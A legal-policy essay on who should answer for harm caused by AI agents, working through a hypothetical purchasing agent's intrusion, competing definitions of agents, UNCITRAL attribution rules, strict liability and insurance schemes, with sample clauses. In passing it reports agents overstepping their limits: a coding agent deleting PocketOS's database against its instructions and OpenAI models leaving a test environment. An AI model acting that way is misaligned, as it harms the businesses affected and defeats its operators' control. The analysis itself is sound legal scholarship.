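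The choice between the deployer and the developer is close. The deployer's measure costs the least, but the developer's prevents more of the loss and leaves society 10,000 euros better off. "Least cost" therefore has to mean the lowest total of precautions and remaining harm, which is 130,000 euros if the deployer acts and 120,000 if the developer does. If the developer's measure had reduced the chance of harm only to 3%, its net gain would have been 60,000 euros and the deployer would have come first. Nobody can estimate such risks to within one percentage point, so the test is much better at ruling out the user than at choosing between the other two.

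It would not be worthwhile for both the developer and the deployer to act. Once the developer has acted, the deployer's measure would cost more than the remaining expected loss of 40,000 euros.

Dividing the loss equally can be the worst solution, even though it looks fair. If each company has to pay a third of any loss regardless of fault, the deployer would have to spend 50,000 euros to reduce its own expected share by 40,000, and the developer would have to spend 80,000 to save about 53,000. Neither they nor the user has a reason to act, so the risk stays at 10% unless the three agree to share the cost of a precaution. A clause that makes everyone responsible "according to their roles" may have the same effect if courts read it as setting fixed shares.

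### Where the test misleads

The table covers a single manufacturer, but many users share one developer, which may need to train its model only once. If 20 manufacturers face the same risk, the developer would spend 80,000 euros to avoid expected losses of 3.2 million, a net gain of 3.12 million. The net gain would be only 1.4 million for a deployer that had to configure each customer's agent separately.

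Sharing one model among many customers can also count against making the developer responsible. A model that refuses to log in to outside systems is less useful to customers with a good reason to log in. If 500 such customers each lose 200 euros' worth of work, the total cost of 100,000 euros turns the net gain of 80,000 for the single manufacturer into a loss of 20,000. The deployer, which knows what its own customers need, would then be the better choice. A calculation for one accident leaves out both effects.

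**The right party may be unable to pay.** If the deployer is a small company with assets of 300,000 euros, it cannot lose more than that, however large the judgment. Blocking outside logins would cost it 50,000 euros but reduce its expected loss by only 18,000 (a six-percentage-point lower chance of losing 300,000), so it would not block them. It would need assets of over 830,000 euros before liability gave it a reason to act. The supplier would also recover at most 300,000 of the 2 million euros it lost. In a commentary, the research institute LawAI argues that liability is well suited to AI because it expects harms to be fairly traceable to particular systems and the companies behind them, but it agrees that existing law does too little to deter very large harms.

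**Victims cannot see who controlled what.** The supplier does not know that the deployer could have reduced the risk to 4% or the developer to 2%. Even the companies' records may not show this, because they may never have estimated it. Srinivasan wants legislators to require traceability before the first serious harms force courts to improvise. Hindsight also makes responsibility harder to judge, because a danger that had a 10% chance of happening looks obvious afterwards.

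Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a version in 1972 that demands less of courts. The judge asks which party was in the best position to calculate which precaution was worth taking and to act on the result, but does not have to make that calculation. In the purchasing case, this again rules out the manufacturer, which could not have known how often such agents break into other companies' systems. The test points to the developer as the responsible party if the danger lay in the model's general behaviour, and to the deployer if it lay in the permissions.

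The test can also assign responsibility to the victim. If the supplier could have reduced the chance to 3% by spending 5,000 euros on stronger login checks, the net gain would have been 135,000 euros, more than any of the three companies could have achieved. A drafter who applied the test here would leave the supplier to bear its own loss, although it never chose to have anything to do with the agent. Most people would find that unjust, and it would allow companies to run agents carelessly at others' expense. It is safer to use the test only to choose among the companies that built or deployed the agent, and to let a court reduce the supplier's compensation if the supplier's security was poor.

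## Rewriting the definition of an AI system

A legal text can assign responsibility for harm only if it covers the system that caused it. The OECD's definition of an AI system already covers AI agents, so the reason to rewrite it is to remove doubts that a defendant could exploit.

### Amending the general definition or adding a second one

Changing the general definition would disrupt the many other texts that depend on it. In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva session on safe AI, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan had based both its guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD's principles. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that the company had tried to build an AI model to match requirements across different regimes. It found that "transparency" means an explainable model in an international technical standard but logs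 and other evidence in the EU AI Act. A country that rewrites the definition of "AI system" on its own adds another such mismatch.

A second definition that begins "An AI agent is an AI system" avoids the problem. Every rule about AI systems still applies to agents, and the drafter can add rules for agents alone. The second definition also clarifies which product the text covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes the provider of an agent from the provider of the model inside it, because they may be different companies with different obligations. In the PocketOS case, "AI system" could mean Anthropic's model or Cursor's coding agent, while "AI agent" clearly means Cursor's product.

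A court might read the new definition as narrowing the general one, and conclude that a system just outside the new definition is not covered at all. Drafters should be able to prevent this by adding one sentence to state that the general definition keeps its full meaning. The new definition is also pointless unless another clause uses the term it defines.

### Definitions in official guidance

A drafter who wants a definition of agents can borrow one from guidance, but the available ones differ a good deal.

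The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) uses "agentic AI" only for systems that coordinate several agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has a much broader definition. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists features that agents usually have and then describes their components, from the model and its instructions to access controls and logs.

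| Guidance | What makes a system an agent | Is a single agent "agentic AI"? | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Performs tasks autonomously and uses tools | No | Can set intermediate goals if agentic |
| AEPD | Uses language models to meet a goal | Yes | Developers, deployers and users |
| OECD expert group | Perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed | Generally no | Leaves it open |
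| IMDA | Plans, decides and acts with some independence over several steps | Yes | The user |

The EDPS wrote in November 2025 that most practical applications were individual agents under significant human oversight, which "cannot be considered Agentic AI". A statute that used "agentic AI" in this sense would not cover the single coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. In July 2026 CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection officers' associations, described agentic AI in nearly the same words as the EDPS.

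The AEPD's one-sentence definition has the opposite fault. It would count a chatbot that translates a letter as an agent, because the chatbot uses a language model to meet a goal. It would also exclude agents built on other techniques, which IMDA notes exist. The AEPD also quotes a draft international standard that defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its objectives, but this definition covers a thermostat.

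These bodies were writing guidance rather than statutes, so they could reasonably describe what agents "usually" do. But a court needs to know whether a particular system meets the definition.

### Whether outputs include actions

The OECD's open list of outputs leaves room for actions, but some doubt remains because the model in an agent produces only text. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a defendant could argue that the AI system's output was a line of text and that an ordinary program deleted the database.

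Adding "actions" to the list would defeat that argument. It would also match the usual wording of the definitions the OECD compared, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. States accepted similar wording for autonomous weapons while insisting that people remain responsible, so it isn't a decisive objection that a system that "acts" sounds as if it could be held responsible. A drafter who still objects to "actions" can instead write "commands that other software or equipment carries out", which is also more exact.

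### Whose objectives they are

Singapore's guidance refers to a "user-defined goal". Most tasks begin with one, but making it a legal condition is risky. If an agent abandons the user's goal for one that nobody gave it, its provider could argue that the system was no longer an agent and that the rules for agents no longer applied.

The AEPD is more careful about the people involved, attributing an agent's behaviour essentially to the developers who design and tune the system, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its specific objectives. But it also says that agents depend on goals and rules people defined beforehand, which does not obviously cover a goal that a model learned in training.

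Salvaggio would go further and name the annotators, moderators, developers and decision-makers whom present definitions leave out. A preamble is a good place for this list. If it were in the definition, a claimant might have to prove each named contribution before the text applied. It is safer for the definition to keep the OECD's "explicit or implicit objectives" and add that these include objectives nobody intended. An AI agent is an AI system, so this addition also covers agents, and the definition of an agent can leave goals out.

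### Degree of autonomy or structure

A definition of an AI system can be based on degree, meaning how much the system does without people, or on structure, meaning how engineers built and connected it. Structure includes whether the system runs in a repeated loop, which other systems it can reach, and what it has permission to do there.

Degree of autonomy is a poor boundary between ordinary AI systems and agents because it can change in the middle of a task. A user who switched on automatic approval would turn an ordinary AI system into an agent, and switching it off would turn it back. A system's structure changes less often, and an inspector can check it by reading the configuration.

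IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how freely it can decide how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. An agent that can delete a database has a large action-space even if a person approves every command. A drafter can define an agent by its structure and let the strictness of the duties vary with its permissions and supervision.

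### What Osmond and Jego found

Osmond and Jego's March 2026 survey contains the fullest argument for structure. It compares eleven documents with the published material of six companies that develop agents, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. Of the eleven documents, the EU AI Act is binding law, most of the others are guidance or voluntary frameworks, one is an academic working paper and one is a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

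Osmond and Jego found four recurring errors. The most common is to describe software in human terms, as the government of New South Wales does when it writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". They argue that such language leads regulators to examine a system's supposed judgement instead of the permissions and code that people chose. Another error, made by the EDPS and the European Commission's report on agentic AI, is to treat the number of cooperating agents as the mark of agency. The EU AI Act, the US standards institute NIST and Singapore treat autonomy as a matter of degree rather than structure.

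The last error is to mistake an agent's memory for learning. In a standard agent, the software saves text from earlier work, then retrieves it and feeds it to an unchanged model. Osmond and Jego warn that a law based on "learning" might demand a new certificate when "the system has not changed at all". Not all regulators make this error, since the AEPD makes the same technical point in a footnote.

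The technical point is correct, but the legal conclusion doesn't follow. Osmond and Jego insist elsewhere that an agent is the whole assembly of model, software and permissions. If so, its stored notes are part of it, and an agent with six months of notes may behave very differently from the one an inspector tested. A rule requiring a new test after large changes in stored memory would be sensible.

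Their account of control is also inconsistent. They write that the developer's instructions and the tool permissions strictly limit an agent's behaviour. Yet they criticise *Treaty-Following AI* for relying on a model to enforce its own compliance, because text in a prompt is not a hard constraint. The second view fits the evidence better, since PocketOS's agent made the deletion despite instructions that barred it.

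Osmond and Jego's criticism of Singapore was out of date when they published it, because they examined the country's general framework of 2020. The digital ministry had announced a new framework on 22 January, more than two months before their survey, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The new framework gives tools and permissions much of the attention they ask for.

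### Testing the definition they propose

Osmond and Jego define an agentic AI system as an autonomous computational system that pursues "defined goals" by perceiving context, planning and executing actions in several steps. It uses "tools, external systems, and other agents", with "minimal human intervention" once someone has set its objectives. It also adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

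This wording repeats most of what they object to. "Perceiving" and "planning" are two of the words they fault in the New South Wales guidance, and "minimal human intervention" is a matter of degree. The "and" before "other agents" could be read to exclude an agent that works alone, though changing it to "or" would fix that. The wording also omits the repeated loop, on which their whole argument rests.

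The closing words are the most serious problem. If an agent must operate within its instructions and guardrails to meet the definition, then the agent that deleted PocketOS's database fell outside the definition when it did so, as did the models that left OpenAI's test environment. A company could defend itself by proving that its product had violated its instructions or guardrails.

The definition works better on systems it should exclude. It excludes a chatbot that only writes text, because the chatbot takes no actions through tools. A nightly backup script is a harder case, because it pursues a defined goal in several steps, uses other systems and runs without help. It is excluded because it doesn't plan or adapt to feedback. The word "planning" separates an agent from a script, though it may be a human word, and a drafter who deletes it has to describe the same difference another way.

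### Three sample clauses

Clause A leaves the general definition alone and explains two of its terms:

> The outputs of an AI system include commands that other software or equipment carries out. Its objectives include any that it acquires in training or use, whether or not a person intended them.

Clause B defines agents by degree, as most guidance does:

> An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little human involvement.

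Clause C defines them by structure:

> An AI agent is an AI system in which software repeatedly carries out operations that a model selects and returns the results to the model so it can select the next one. The operations must be of different kinds, and at least one must be able to change something outside the system or obtain information that is not public. A system is an AI agent even if a person approves each operation or the system departs from its instructions.

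An ordinary thermostat follows a rule its maker wrote, so it infers nothing and is not an AI system under any of the clauses. The table therefore uses a thermostat that learns a household's habits.

| System | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only writes text | AI system, as before | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Learning thermostat | AI system; switching on the heating is an output | Agent, since it runs for months unattended | Not an agent, since it does only one kind of thing |
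| Purchasing agent | AI system; logging in to the supplier's system is an output | Agent if it runs alone, doubtful if a person approves each step | Agent in both cases |

Clause B misclassifies the thermostat and is unreliable on the purchasing agent. Clause C works better, but only because it includes the phrase "of different kinds". Without that phrase the thermostat would qualify, since a model selects a setting, software applies it to the boiler, and the new temperature goes back to the model. The phrase would also exclude a trading program that only places orders, so a financial regulator would need a separate rule. Clause C would probably cover self-driving cars, and a country with its own law on them may want to exclude them.

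A chatbot that can search the public web is not an agent under Clause C, but it becomes one when the user connects it to a private mailbox. That seems the right place to draw the line, because the chatbot can then expose or alter something that belongs to somebody.

The words "able to" prevent a company from keeping a system outside the definition by forbidding on paper what the software could still do. "Permitted to" would be easier for companies to apply, since they know which permissions they gave. Under "able to", a company may discover only after an incident that a system it thought was closed was an agent.

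### What a definition leaves undecided

Under Clauses A and C, the text covers the purchasing agent whether or not anybody approved its steps. But neither clause specifies whether the manufacturer, the deployer or the developer owes the supplier the 2 million euros it lost, or whether the supplier has to prove fault. Even a perfect definition in Article 3 of the EU AI Act would not by itself entitle the supplier to compensation. Osmond and Jego warn that a poor definition shifts liability to the wrong companies, but this can happen only if some other clause makes the covered companies liable.

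Writing responsibility into the definition, for instance by defining an AI agent as a system "for which an operator is responsible", would have the opposite effect to the one the drafter wanted. If an anonymous user set an agent running and nobody could identify an operator, the system would not meet the definition, and none of the rules for agents would apply to it.

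## Writing the clause that says who answers

A definition cannot settle who pays for harm, so a legal text needs a separate clause for that. Legislators have four main models. They can treat the agent's act as the act of its user, give duties to whoever controls the agent, make a company liable without fault, or place all liability on one insured party. The supplier in the purchasing case, which lost 2 million euros to a manufacturer's agent, would fare very differently under each model.

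### Treating the agent's act as the user's

International rules on who answers for a machine's acts are older than the current debate and come from contract law. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws, which parliaments can copy or adapt. Under Article 13 of its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a message counts as the sender's if it came from a system programmed by the sender, or on the sender's behalf, to run automatically. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (1999) warned against reading the law as giving computers rights and obligations. More than 90 States had enacted the model law by 2024.

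A convention on electronic contracts followed in 2005. Under its Article 12, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed the automated actions that formed it. The explanatory note, UNCITRAL's *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), acknowledged that the attribution rules of the time were based on the assumption that systems never go beyond their preset programming. Later systems might learn from experience, write their own new instructions and "act autonomously, and not just automatically". UNCITRAL offered no separate rule for them. Its general principle was that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for the computer's messages. UNCITRAL also rejected the comparison with a human sales agent, whose employer can sometimes limit its own liability when the agent misbehaves.

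UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all States that December. The law covers systems that can act without human review, including those whose output nobody can predict exactly. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken a system's action. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and that person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

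In its guide to the 2024 law, UNCITRAL (2025) described automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". This rests on the old argument that a tool has no volition of its own, so its results are attributed to whoever uses it. UNCITRAL wrote "action" instead of "decision" in Article 5 to avoid implying that software has a will. But Article 7 doesn't depend on this argument. It treats an unexpected action like an expected one, and a court never has to ask whether the system had anything resembling a will, so a drafter can copy the rule without the claim about tools.

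UNCITRAL wants courts to decide who "uses" a system by finding the person with the strongest link to the action. They should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the type of contract and the customs of the trade. The user does not have to know about the individual steps.

Article 8, which is optional, protects the user. Suppose a manufacturer normally buys 400 valves a month, and its agent orders 40,000. Article 7 attributes the order to the manufacturer. Under Article 8, the seller cannot rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. A hundredfold increase should make any seller suspicious. If the agent had ordered 600 valves, the seller would have had no reason to question the order, and the manufacturer would have to pay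 for them. The "should have known" test also works when the seller's own software accepts the order in a fraction of a second and no employee knows about it.

American law reaches a similar result under a different rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, probably allows software to bind its user without human review, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. But an individual may cancel a purchase if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a company cannot remove this right in its terms. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies have responded with confirmation prompts and spending limits. Article 8 depends on what the seller noticed, so it gives developers of purchasing agents less reason to add such features.

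A clause on the UNCITRAL model could read:

> An AI agent's action in forming or performing a contract is the action of the person who uses the agent for that contract, even if the action was unexpected. The other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

Businesses can refine such a clause in their own contracts. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms that build on the 2024 law. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

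### Why the rule does not work for strangers

Attribution to the user works between contracting parties because they have chosen to deal with each other. They can limit the size of orders, check unusual ones by telephone, or charge more for the risk. Attribution also settles most of the dispute, because once the order counts as the manufacturer's, the manufacturer owes the price.

The supplier in the purchasing case had no contract to negotiate. Without one, attribution would also not be enough for a claim, because the supplier would still have to show that the intrusion was a wrong for which the manufacturer must pay. UNCITRAL describes attribution as a preliminary step to liability and leaves liability to other law. The 2024 law would not apply to the intrusion anyway, because breaking into a computer neither forms nor performs a contract.

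Article 7 would work poorly if a legislator copied it into a general law on AI, although UNCITRAL suggests that the ideas behind the law may guide States outside contracts. The article attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and nobody used the agent for the purpose of breaking in. A court could decide that the purpose was to save money and attribute the intrusion to the manufacturer, the company with the most expensive and least effective means of preventing it. The article would not attribute the intrusion to the deployer, because UNCITRAL deliberately left out companies that offer an automated system as a service. The manufacturer could still sue the deployer separately.

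Article 10 is more useful to strangers. Under it, a party that fails to comply with the law does not escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the case was a simple consumer dispute and does not bind American courts, but thinks autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defence. Article 10 removes the defence that an automated system was used, but it does not create a claim. UNCITRAL also considered requiring operators to make sure that their systems complied with the law, but dropped the idea as its focus moved from operators to contracting parties. A drafter concerned with strangers has good reason to revive it.

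### Giving duties to whoever has control

A clause can attach a duty to each power someone has over an AI agent. Whoever sets the agent's permissions must set them sensibly, and whoever can stop it must monitor it. Such proposals are common. Just Security calls on governments and companies to limit what an agent's architecture lets it do and to run systems that detect failures. Research ICT Africa recommends mandatory traceability and permissions to interrupt an agent. These measures become enforceable duties only when a text assigns each one to a party.

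The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models makes such an assignment, but only within each company. Its Commitment 8 requires model providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, focuses on the allocation because providers most need clarification there. A victim cannot sue under the code, but requiring resources for each responsibility would protect the junior employee whom a company might otherwise name as "responsible for the agent".

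A clause for use between companies and strangers could read:

> Whoever sets an AI agent's permissions must limit them to what its task requires. Whoever can stop the agent must take reasonable steps to monitor it, and must stop it if it goes beyond its task. Whoever can record its actions must keep the records until the time limit for claims has passed. Anyone who breaches one of these duties is liable for harm that fulfilling it would have prevented.

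Each duty in the clause refers to a power that an investigator can verify. The clause avoids the words "human control", whose meaning States have disputed for years in the weapons talks.

In the purchasing case, the deployer's default permissions allowed the agent to log in to outside systems. If the agent did not need that access to look for savings, the deployer breached its duty. The supplier would then have to show that blocking such logins would have prevented the loss. On the invented figures from the least-cost test, a block reduced the chance of an intrusion from 10% to 4%, so it would have prevented six intrusions in ten, which is enough in courts that apply a more-likely-than-not standard. Closer supervision by the manufacturer would have prevented only one in ten, so a claim against it for poor monitoring would fail. Under the words "would have prevented", a party that could have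 done little is therefore not liable, and the court does not have to compare anyone's costs.

A company can avoid its duties under the clause by giving up control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer's agent, so it has a duty to monitor. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer cut anyone off, so the duty ends, even though the risk may have grown. A deployer could likewise design an agent without a stop button. The drafter can reduce the problem by requiring every company that offers an agent to keep a means of stopping it, but that is hard to require of a developer that has already published its model. The clause also gives the supplier nothing if everyone performed their duties and the agent still got in.

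### Identity and records

A duty is of little use to a victim who cannot tell whose agent caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) examines the protocols that agents use to identify themselves and connect to other software. It finds that a protocol can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to do so. For example, an agent may hold a valid password that an employee had no right to give it.

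Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms while the agent worked, and whoever gave the agent its authority could revoke it. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. Costa Rica's co-chair had asked for much the same in Geneva.

A registry would help with agents that request access openly. A bank could refuse a payment request from an unregistered agent, and would know whom to sue if a registered one misbehaved. But the purchasing agent entered without permission, and agents that do so would not usually identify themselves. The supplier would have to trace the intrusion to an account or a server before it could look up the deployer in the registry, and the entry would not establish what the deployer owed.

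Records are more useful after an intrusion, but only if they have been kept. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a victim has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so a company could lawfully delete the decisive log long before the deadline for claims. The sample clause therefore ties the retention period to that deadline.

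The Act's logging duties also start late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that an amending regulation had delayed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. A general purchasing agent would probably not be high-risk, so these duties might never apply to it.

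UNCITRAL considered a disclosure rule for its 2024 law. Delegates mentioned information such as the identity of the party deploying the system, its operation logs and any malfunctions. UNCITRAL left the matter to other laws because it did not want one set of contract rules for people and another for machines. That reason is weaker for accidents, because an agent can produce a log of its actions that a human wrongdoer would not, and the rules should make use of it.

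### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a party can be liable however careful it was. The EU is about to apply a form of this rule to AI agents. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats software as a product. A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, and cannot use a contract term to escape liability to a victim. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

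The victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can continue to learn after its release and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so a victim could claim against the developer of the model as well as the company that built the agent. If both are liable, either may have to pay the whole amount.

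A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge when it released the product. Member States may remove this defence, and it is also becoming harder to use. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible actions a known kind of harm, and that the law generally asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Their argument concerns negligence, but the same incidents would count against a company that pleaded scientific ignorance.

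The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the victim used the property only for professional purposes. The rule for data is stricter, and covers destruction only if the victim did not use the data for professional purposes at all. If an agent erased a family's photographs, the directive would cover the loss. It would not cover PocketOS's database or the supplier's 2 million euros, because only natural persons can claim. It also excludes ordinary financial losses. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning of 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any financial losses it causes.

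The directive also applies only once a company has placed a product on the market or put it into service. The OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion was never on sale, so this limit alone would probably have been a serious obstacle to a claim.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 European Parliament debate in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger "innovative", and wanted a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

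Someone whose charger explodes at home can already claim under product liability law, and from 9 December someone whose AI agent injures them can too. A business next door that suffers damage has no such claim. The AI Act does not give it one, since a regulator can fine a company under the Act without the victim receiving anything. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have introduced strict liability.

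A drafter who wants strict liability to protect businesses has to write it, and the obvious wording goes too far. If a deployer had to pay for any financial loss its agent caused, it would owe money to every supplier that lost a contract because the agent found a cheaper one. Losing business to a competitor is not a legal wrong. The clause therefore needs a test of what the agent did:

> The deployer of an AI agent must compensate anyone not party to its contracts whom the agent harms by an act that would be unlawful if a person had done it knowingly. The deployer is liable even if it was not at fault, both during testing and after release.

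Under this clause, the supplier recovers 2 million euros from the deployer if it proves the intrusion, the loss and whose agent was responsible. The supplier does not have to understand the agent's training or show what anyone foresaw. The clause includes the word "knowingly" because many computer offences require knowledge, and a defendant would otherwise argue that software has no knowledge.

The main weakness is how much the deployer could owe. An agent that disables a payment network for an afternoon could cause small losses to a hundred thousand shops, and the deployer would have to compensate all of them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability will discourage companies from using agents unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Some discouragement is desirable, because a company that cannot pay for the harm its agents cause should perhaps not run them.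 But the threat of a judgment does not discourage a deployer with too few assets to pay it, and the shops would still go without compensation.

### Naming one party in advance

Treaties solved the problem of the insolvent defendant in two industries where accidents can be very large. They did so through channelling, which places all liability for a kind of harm on one named party, whoever was at fault, and usually requires that party to carry insurance.

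The nuclear conventions, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, make the operator of the nuclear installation liable for an accident. Victims cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The negotiators in Paris wanted to spare victims a long dispute over which company was responsible. They also wanted to spare every supplier the cost of insuring against the same accident, since insurers could provide only limited cover. The Vienna convention leaves little room for argument about who the operator is, because it defines the operator as the person the State has designated or recognised.

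Under the revised Paris convention, the operator is liable for at least 700 million euros per accident. Parties to a supplementary convention add public money. The State where the installation stands brings the total to 1.2 billion euros, and all the parties together bring it to 1.5 billion.

The 1969 convention on oil spills from tankers, revised in 1992, makes the ship's registered owner liable without fault, except in a few cases such as war. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the charterer unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. France's highest court used this exception in 2012 to hold the oil company Total liable for the wreck of the *Erika*.

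The treaty caps the owner's liability at an amount that rises with the size of the ship. It sets the cap in special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth somewhat more than a US dollar. The cap is 4.51 million units for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, and each further ton adds 631, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a tanker of 50,000 tons, it is therefore about 32.9 million. The cap doesn't apply if the owner caused the spill intentionally or recklessly. Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

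If the damage exceeds the cap, an international fund pays the rest, up to a total of 203 million units, including the owner's share. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, so the shipping and oil industries share the cost. A further fund raises the total to 750 million in the States that have joined it. Victims sue in the State where the pollution occurred, and other States parties must recognise the judgment. A similar rule for AI would solve one of the supplier's worst problems, since none of the AI texts determines where it can sue.

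### Whether AI has a shipowner

A shipowner is easy to name because each ship has an entry in a public register, and a port can turn away a ship without an insurance certificate. AI agents have no such register, and a company can start a thousand copies of one in a minute.

The developer is poorly suited to answer for harm an agent causes, because it does not see what each customer allows the agent to do and would have to insure against permissions that other companies chose. It is still the most tempting choice, since there are few large developers and they can afford insurance. The user is even less suitable than the developer, because many users are individuals or small firms that could have done little to prevent the harm.

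That leaves the deployer, which sets the agent's permissions and normally holds the customer's account. The comparison is imperfect because several companies may share the work. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI systems, and it defined two kinds of operator. The "frontend operator" has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. The "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. A victim could have claimed from either, which is better than having no defendant but does not really channel liability to one party.

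A register could give each agent the equivalent of a shipowner if the law required exactly one operator per agent. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would allow several legal persons for one system, so a drafter who wanted to channel liability to one operator would have to narrow it. Any service that agents need, such as a bank, a cloud host or a company that sells access to models, would be the equivalent of a port. ActuIA describes a bank that blocks agents that use its customers' login details, so this kind of gatekeeping is already possible.

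> The registered operator of an AI agent is liable to anyone outside its contracts whom the agent harms by an unlawful act. The operator is liable even if it was not at fault, but only up to a set amount. Nobody else is liable to those victims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. The operator must insure the full amount, and victims may claim from the insurer. The operator may recover from other companies that contributed to the harm. If an agent has no registered operator, whoever runs it or offers it to others is liable without limit.

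Without the last sentence, nobody would be liable for an unregistered agent unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly, and the most dangerous operators would have the best reason not to register. The oil convention has a similar fallback, which makes whoever owns the ship liable if it is unregistered.

Suppose the deployer is the registered operator, the cap is 1.5 million euros, and a fund covers larger losses. The supplier receives 1.5 million euros from the insurer and 500,000 from the fund, even though the deployer has assets of only 300,000.

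Insurance can also restore the deployer's reason to take care. On the earlier figures, blocking outside logins cost 50,000 euros but saved the small deployer only 18,000. An insurer facing a 10% chance of paying 1.5 million euros would charge at least 150,000. With the logins blocked, the chance would fall to 4% and the insurer could charge 60,000. Spending 50,000 would then save the deployer 90,000 in premiums, so it would block them. This works only if the insurer checks the agent's permissions and bases the premium on them, and if the cap is not too low. With a cap of 800,000 euros, the saving would be only 48,000, less than the cost of blocking the logins, so the deployer would leave them open.

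Setting the cap is harder for agents than for ships. A tanker's tonnage is a fair guide to how much oil it could spill, but the damage an agent could do depends more on the systems it can reach than on the size of its model. A cap that rose with an agent's permissions would make more sense, although permissions change far more often than tonnage.

Channelling weakens everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. If victims cannot sue the developer and the operator cannot recover from it, the developer has no financial reason to train its model better. The nuclear conventions severely restrict such recovery, whereas the oil convention lets the owner still claim against others. The sample clause follows the oil convention because AI developers can do much more about the risk than most suppliers of reactor parts. A fund could reinforce this by charging developers according to what customers pay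 to run their models, as the oil fund charges the companies that receive the oil.

Insurers may not offer the cover, or may price it beyond what most deployers can pay. They had records of shipwrecks before the oil treaties, but they have few records of agents breaking into other companies' systems, because such agents are so recent. A legislator could begin with a low compulsory amount of insurance and a larger public fund, and raise the compulsory amount as claims accumulated. Taxpayers would carry part of the industry's risk until then.

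### When the victim cannot prove what happened

All four clauses still require the victim to prove something. Even under strict liability, the supplier has to show that an agent entered its system and whose agent it was. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions does not help, since UNCITRAL says the rule was not meant to create presumptions or assign the burden of proof.

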